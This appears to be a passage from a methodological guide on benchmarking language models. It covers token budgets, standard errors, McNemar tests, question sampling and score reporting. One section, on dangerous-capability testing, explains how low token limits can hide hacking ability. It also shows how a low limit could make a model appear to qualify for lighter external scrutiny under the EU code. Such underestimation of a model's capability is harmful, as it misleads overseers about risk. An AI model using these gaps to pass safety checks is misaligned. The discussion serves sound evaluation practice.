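AISI has used a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to track progress in hacking ability, which keeps results from different years comparable. AISI notes that this limit understates what the best models can do.

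| Evaluator and test | Limit | What is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, ordinary models | 16,384 output tokens | Generation limit |
| Artificial Analysis, reasoning models | The developer's stated maximum | Prompts and grading, with effort settings listed separately |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | 1 million tokens, forced answer from 660,000 | Token limit for the whole attempt |
| AISI, hacking trend | 2.5 million tokens per task | Token limit for the whole attempt |
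| McFadyen and colleagues | 5 to 30 million tokens | Tokens used, at every point on the curve |

None of these policies equalizes cost or time across models. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish cost figures, so readers can adjust for cost afterwards. This is usually better than fixing cost in advance, because when prices change, readers can update the comparison without generating the responses again.

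### Budgets for safety decisions

An evaluator choosing a model for a product can reasonably impose the product's limit. But when the evaluator is testing whether a model is dangerous, the people who might misuse it choose their own budget. A low limit can then hide a harmful capability, which is a worse error than overstating one. Giving every model the same limit doesn't fix this, because the evaluator needs to know what the model can do, not just how it compares with others.

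AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens but might succeed at 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for stronger safeguards. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would not see this improvement. AISI found that success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so the gain in the example is roughly 5 percentage points per doubling.

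Low success rates can matter even without a larger budget per attempt, because many attacks need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently 5% of the time, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success.

Fixed budgets also cut off the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models need more tokens for hacking and software engineering tasks that would take a skilled person longer. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

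AISI measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also increased the estimated rate of progress over the past year by about 60%, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

These results come from long tasks in which a model can test its work and recover from mistakes. HealthBench scores barely changed in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, so a huge budget isn't always necessary. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. If the model is still solving new tasks at the largest budget tested, its score is only a lower bound.

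Large token budgets can cost less than one might expect. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. AISI also describes a way to find an economical limit by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As the limit rises, this cost per success falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises because attempts that will fail anyway use more tokens. The lowest point shows what a success costs an efficient attacker, but not the most a model can do, since the model may need a higher limit to solve harder tasks.

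The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires adequate test budgets but gives no figure. The code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk of "under-elicitation", meaning tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and lists adapting the compute available during the test as one method. Signatories must at least match what relevant misusers could get out of the model, and also match how they expect customers to use it.

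Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires compute budgets that allow for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". A recital adds that risk assessment should consider the computing resources available when people use the model. A test at 4,096 tokens would be hard to defend under these provisions if customers could run the same model with 100,000. But the chapter does not define "sufficiently long", and a developer could argue for quite different limits.

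A low token limit could also weaken a test used to decide how much scrutiny a model gets. Under the code, a developer can skip independent outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an approved reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If the new model writes longer traces, a low limit could lower its score enough that it appears to meet this condition, as model L would against model S at 4,096 tokens. The code has other conditions, including no known difference that would materially raise the risk, and calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error. A check on how many responses hit the limit would be easy to add.

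According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies share the intention not to underestimate a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records two ways of adapting compute in practice: flexible token limits in hacking tests, and results over five attempts in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither guarantees an adequate budget. For example, five attempts that all stop too early can miss an ability that one longer attempt would reveal.

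## Spending a fixed budget and reporting the result

An evaluator who has settled the terms of a comparison may still be unable to afford running every model on every question. Suppose there are ten models to test on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, and the budget pays for full chain-of-thought runs on three of the models, or 36,096 reasoned responses. For simplicity, assume that a reasoned response costs the same from every model and that a direct answer costs 2% as much. The evaluator could spend the budget in four ways.

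| Design | What the models answer | Reasoned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Three full runs | Three models answer every question with CoT | 36,096 |
| Shared sample | All ten answer the same 3,609 random questions with CoT | 36,090 |
| Direct plus sample | All ten answer every question directly, and the same 3,368 random questions with CoT | 33,680 |
| Selected questions | All ten answer every question directly, and use CoT on 3,368 questions of the types that reasoning helps most | 33,680 |

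To choose between them, the evaluator needs to know how large a gap between two models each design can detect.

### The error in one score

A score on a limited set of questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in the set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

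√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard error is about 3.6 points for a score of 50% on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval, so the GPQA-Diamond score is 50% plus or minus 7 points.

An evaluator who only wants to estimate the model's score on the whole benchmark can multiply the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*), as with the cost pilot. For 3,609 of 12,032 questions, the factor is 0.84.

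The formula assumes the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Such underestimates seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. When questions share a passage, the evaluator should sample whole passages.

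### Two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 735 | 65 |
| **A wrong** | 35 | 165 |

On the same 1,000 questions, A scores 80% and B scores 77%. The 900 questions that both get right or both get wrong provide no evidence about which is better. The other 100 are discordant pairs, where only one is correct, and A is correct on 65 of them.

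McNemar's test, which the ranking study used, turns this split into a single statistic. With *b* wins for one model and *c* for the other, it is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which here is 30² / 100 = 9. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 9 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.003. When there are fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, an exact binomial calculation is safer.

The standard error of the difference also depends on the discordant pairs. If they make up a share *d* of the questions and the gap is small, it is roughly

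√(*d* / *n*).

With 10% discordant pairs on 1,000 questions, the paired standard error is 1 point, so A's lead of 3 points is three standard errors. An evaluator with only the two percentages would have to combine two separate standard errors, which gives 1.8 points, and the same lead would no longer be significant. Miller recommends the paired calculation for this reason. It needs no extra model runs, but it requires giving both models the same questions and saving each model's result on every question.

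### How many questions a 2-point lead needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of *δ* at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *d* / *δ*²

questions. Miller derives a more general version that separates the effect of question difficulty from the randomness in a model's answers. For a lead of 2 points, the simple formula gives the following.

| Discordant pairs | Questions needed |
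|---|---|
| 5% | about 980 |
| 10% | about 1,960 |
| 20% | about 3,920 |
| 30% | about 5,890 |
| Different questions for each model, scores near 80% | about 6,500 per model |

A pilot shows roughly which row applies. GPQA-Diamond has too few questions for any of the rows. With 10% discordant pairs, the smallest lead it can reliably detect is 6.3 points.

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false leads on average. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this by applying Holm's procedure across all the pairs, including those the evaluator might not have planned to report. The smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, the next below 0.05/44, and so on. A's 65–35 win over B would fail the first threshold. A pair that has to meet that threshold needs about twice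 as many questions as the table shows.

### What the designs buy

The next table applies these formulas to the case, with 10% discordant pairs and no correction for multiple comparisons.

| Design | Pairs compared with CoT | Standard error of an 80% score | Smallest reliable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full runs | 3 | 0.36 points | 0.8 points |
| Shared sample | 45 | 0.67 points | 1.5 points |
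| Direct plus sample | 45 | 0.69 points | 1.5 points |

Three full runs can detect a lead about half as large, but they leave out 42 of the 45 comparisons. That makes sense if the other seven models were never serious candidates, but little sense if the evaluator hopes to guess their scores afterwards, because the effect of reasoning can vary widely between models. On a multiple-choice test of actuarial questions, *ActuBench* (2026) compares each of six models with its own reasoning mode. Five models' scores changed by between −2 and about +4 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13.

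The shared sample is the simplest way to compare all ten models, but its size depends on how much each model writes per question, which is rarely the same. On *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese logic benchmark, median reasoning length ranged from 15,200 tokens for one model to 52,700 for another. If one of the ten models uses 3.5 times as much of the budget per question as each of the others, the same budget covers 2,888 shared questions instead of 3,609, and every standard error grows by about 12%. This increase is small enough to justify keeping that model in the comparison.

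Collecting direct answers to every question reduces the CoT sample by only 241 questions per model. The evaluator then has a complete table of direct scores and can measure each model's CoT gain on the same questions.

The direct answers can also correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose a model scores 80% with CoT on the sample and 60% directly on the same questions, but 61% directly on the whole benchmark. The sample is evidently a little harder for it than average. The corrected CoT score is

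80 + *λ* × (61 − 60),

where *λ* is the model's CoT accuracy on sample questions it got right directly, minus its CoT accuracy on those it got wrong. If these are 93% and 60%, *λ* is 0.33 and the corrected score is 80.3%.

The correction improves precision only slightly. With these numbers, the correlation between direct and CoT results is about 0.4, and the variance falls by the square of that, about 16%. The resulting estimate of the full-benchmark score has a standard error of 0.53 points, against 0.56 for the slightly larger shared sample. The main reason to choose this design is the second column of scores, and it is the best default when most of the models can answer directly.

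### Which questions to sample

A plain random sample can contain too many questions from one subject by chance. Stratified sampling prevents this by drawing from each subject separately, in proportion to its size. The gain in precision is usually small. If a model scores 90% on half of the benchmark and 70% on the other half, stratifying reduces the standard error by about 3%. An evaluator who draws the same number of questions from subjects of different sizes has to weight the results by subject size, or the average will differ from the full benchmark's average.

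Other methods look for a small set of especially informative questions. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed for exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−*αθ* + *β*)),

where *α* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones and *β* describes its difficulty. Polo and colleagues used several kinds of ability at once. They estimated the values for each question from about 300 models that had already taken the whole benchmark, grouped questions with similar values, and kept the one nearest the centre of each group. Each chosen question counts in proportion to the size of its group. With 100 MMLU questions and a further adjustment from the fitted formula, their estimates were off by about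 2 points on average and almost never by more than 4.

The advantage over random sampling shrinks when there are fewer past results to learn from. In *CoT-Core*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT to 25 models and tested it on 100 others. They also tested their own method, which groups questions by the reasoning a small model writes for them. The table gives the average error in points.

| Benchmark | Share of questions | Random | IRT | CoT-Core |
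|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1% | 3.30 | 2.53 | 3.24 |
| MMLU | 10% | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1% | 3.11 | 3.79 | 2.96 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | 20% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 20% | 5.36 | 5.13 | 5.16 |

On MMLU-Pro, IRT did worse than random sampling at every size. CoT-Core did slightly better at most sizes, but it needs a written solution to every question before it can choose any. This budget covers 30% of MMLU-Pro, and at that level neither method offers much.

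A small average error doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models have to be before a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 MMLU-Pro questions, no method could rank models less than 3.5 points apart that reliably. From about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the methods they tested, and they suggest at least 500 random questions for a 2-point difference.

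That is far fewer than the 1,960 in the earlier table because the standard is lower. Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true lead of only 0.84 standard errors, while detecting that lead with a significance test 80% of the time requires 2.8. The significance test therefore needs about 11 times as many questions.

### Whether small subsets work for new models

A subset fitted to old models may not suit newer ones. The models in Yauney and colleagues' study scored between 10% and 59% on MMLU-Pro, well below the scores of current reasoning models. Polo and colleagues warned in 2024 that a rapid rise in model ability could cause errors, and recommended refitting the subsets regularly.

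*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this by comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 questions per new model. When the new models resembled the old ones, taking a random sample and fitting a simple regression reduced the error by 37% compared with averaging the sample. When the new models were better than any of the old ones, most methods did no better than the plain average. The exception was a correction of the same form as the one above, with other models' results in place of direct answers, and its gains were modest.

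The most recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built subsets from older models and tested them on newer ones. Random sampling had an average error of 2.01 points, against 2.27 for tinyBenchmarks. This is the closest we have to a test on reasoning models, but it separates models by age, not by whether they reason, so it remains unclear whether the result holds for reasoning models.

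Ling and colleagues' method, BestRand, reduced the error to 1.73 points. It draws 128 random subsets, checks how five "probe" models score on each, and keeps the subset whose scores best match those on a larger pool. Running five reasoning models as probes would use up the budget here. But an evaluator who already has direct answers from all ten models could instead pick a sample on which the models' direct scores match their direct scores on the full benchmark. None of these studies tested direct answers as a guide to CoT scores, so the benefit is uncertain. The evaluator must also choose the sample before seeing any CoT results.

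### More questions or more attempts

A model that samples its tokens at random may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's notation, the variance of the score is

(Var(*x*) + *σ*² / *K*) / *n*,

where *x* is the model's long-run accuracy on a question, *σ*² is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and *K* is the number of attempts. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

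For a fixed number of responses, adding new questions lowers the standard error more than repeating old ones. If question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, one attempt at each of 3,609 questions gives a standard error of 0.83 points, while three attempts at each of 1,203 questions give 1.07. Repeats become useful when no new questions are available. In a 198-question example from Miller, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

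Repeated attempts narrow the interval more for some models than for others. In 2026, the job-search company Indeed tested five small models on MMLU-Pro's mathematics and biology questions, with five attempts per question in each condition. In mathematics, using five attempts instead of one narrowed the interval for Gemma 3 12B's CoT gain by only 3%, because the gain came from the same questions every time. The reduction for Qwen 3 8B was 54%. Its scores hardly differed between the two prompts, probably because it reasons by default, so most of the measured difference was noise.

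All the attempts at one question count as a single observation. Treating 198 questions with ten attempts each as 1,980 questions would make the standard error far too small. Averaging the attempts also gives a different result from voting. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time on every question with two possible answers would average 70%, but would score 78% with a majority vote over three attempts. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

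### Reasoning only where it should help

About 42% of MMLU-Pro questions involve an equals sign, and those questions account for most of the benchmark's CoT gain, so spending the whole reasoning budget on them looks efficient. The budget would cover 3,368 of the roughly 5,050 such questions for all ten models, and the models would answer every other question directly.

These questions are hard to find in advance, because that count includes questions with "=" only in the model's response. An evaluator can search the question text without running the model, but a question about a discounted price may contain no equals sign even though its solution has several. The evaluator can search the response only after spending compute on the reasoning. Selecting questions this way could also give different models different questions, because one model may write an equals sign where another doesn't.

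One solution is to have a single low-compute model write out reasoning for the whole benchmark, label the questions from its responses, and use those labels for all ten models. If that model uses a tenth as much compute as the others, the labelling takes about 3% of the budget. A person or a classifier could also label the questions from their text. Whichever method the evaluator uses, they have to fix the labelling rule before the main run and apply the same rule to every model.

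Using CoT only on the questions a model got wrong is unfair. Suppose a model scores 60% answering directly on a four-option exam, and the evaluator gives it a second attempt with CoT on the other 40%. Even if the reasoning were worthless, random guessing on those questions would add 10 points, and the model couldn't lose any points because the questions it got right aren't retried.

Even with a fair rule, the combined score is not a CoT score, because it leaves out any effect of reasoning on the other 58% of questions. That effect differs between models. In biology, where few questions need calculation, Indeed measured a CoT gain of 4.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and a loss of 0.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If those figures held for all the unselected questions, the gap between the two models would be wrong by about 3 points. That error is twice the smallest lead the shared sample can detect, and more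 data on the selected questions would not correct it.

The evaluator can report the selected questions as a separate test of calculation, which is fair to every model. To estimate a full CoT score, the evaluator also has to sample some of the other questions and weight each group's score by its share of the benchmark. This is the direct plus sample design with a stratified sample.

### A record for each score

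Readers can judge a comparison only if the evaluator publishes how each score was produced. For generated answers, Verma asks evaluators to report the generation limit, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the conditions that stopped generation. The table adds the other choices that can change a score, with invented entries for one model.

| Item | Example entry |
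|---|---|
| Model | Model A, exact version, default effort setting |
| Condition | Chain-of-thought, with the full prompt attached |
| Scoring method | Generate-and-parse |
| Questions | All 12,032 |
| Samples | One per question, at the developer's recommended temperature |
| Generation limit | 32,768 tokens, with no separate reasoning budget |
| Output length | Median 900 tokens, mean 2,100, 95th percentile 8,400 |
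| Truncation rate | 0.6% |
| Stopping rule | End marker or generation limit, then a forced answer |
| Extraction rule | Last "answer is" followed by a letter; 0.3% unreadable, counted as wrong |
| Software | Provider or inference engine, version and dates |
| Cost | $256, at $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens |
| Missing results | Models C and D have no CoT score because of cost |

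The extraction entry needs a figure for each model and condition. In Indeed's biology test, CoT appeared to lower Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 17.4 points, but 31% of its CoT responses had no readable answer, compared with 2% of its direct responses.

The software entry matters because the inference engine, the program that runs a model's calculations, can change the measured accuracy. Verma cites a 2026 survey that ran one reasoning model on GSM8K through five engines with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Accuracy varied by 16.6 points.

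### Repairing a mixed-condition table

Suppose an evaluator has published these invented MMLU-Pro results, with a footnote saying that A and B used chain-of-thought.

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 84.1% |
| 2 | B | 81.0% |
| 3 | C | 72.5% |
| 4 | D | 70.8% |

The evaluator's files also contain a direct score for A, which is missing from the table. A corrected table has a separate column for each condition and lists the models alphabetically. Standard errors are in parentheses, as Miller suggests.

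| Model | Direct answer, 12,032 questions | CoT, 12,032 questions | Reason for the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.7% (0.4) | 84.1% (0.3) | |
| B | | 81.0% (0.4) | Reasoning cannot be switched off |
| C | 72.5% (0.4) | | CoT run too expensive |
| D | 70.8% (0.4) | | CoT run too expensive |

A led C by 11.6 points in the original table, but C leads A by 2.8 points when both answer directly. With CoT, A beats B. The results don't show whether C would beat A or B with CoT, and they don't support any comparison of B with C or D.

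The blanks should stay blank. Adding A's gain of 14.4 points to C's score would put C first at 86.9%, but A's gain is weak evidence of what C's would be. An overall rank or an average across the two columns would bring back the original problem.

Below the main table, the evaluator can list the paired differences within each column. For example, C leads A by 2.8 points with direct answers, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.6 if the two disagree on 20% of the questions. To fill the blanks for C and D, the evaluator could run both on a random sample of 2,000 questions and compare the results with A's and B's existing responses to the same questions. That would take 4,000 new reasoned responses, about a sixth of the 24,064 needed for two full runs.
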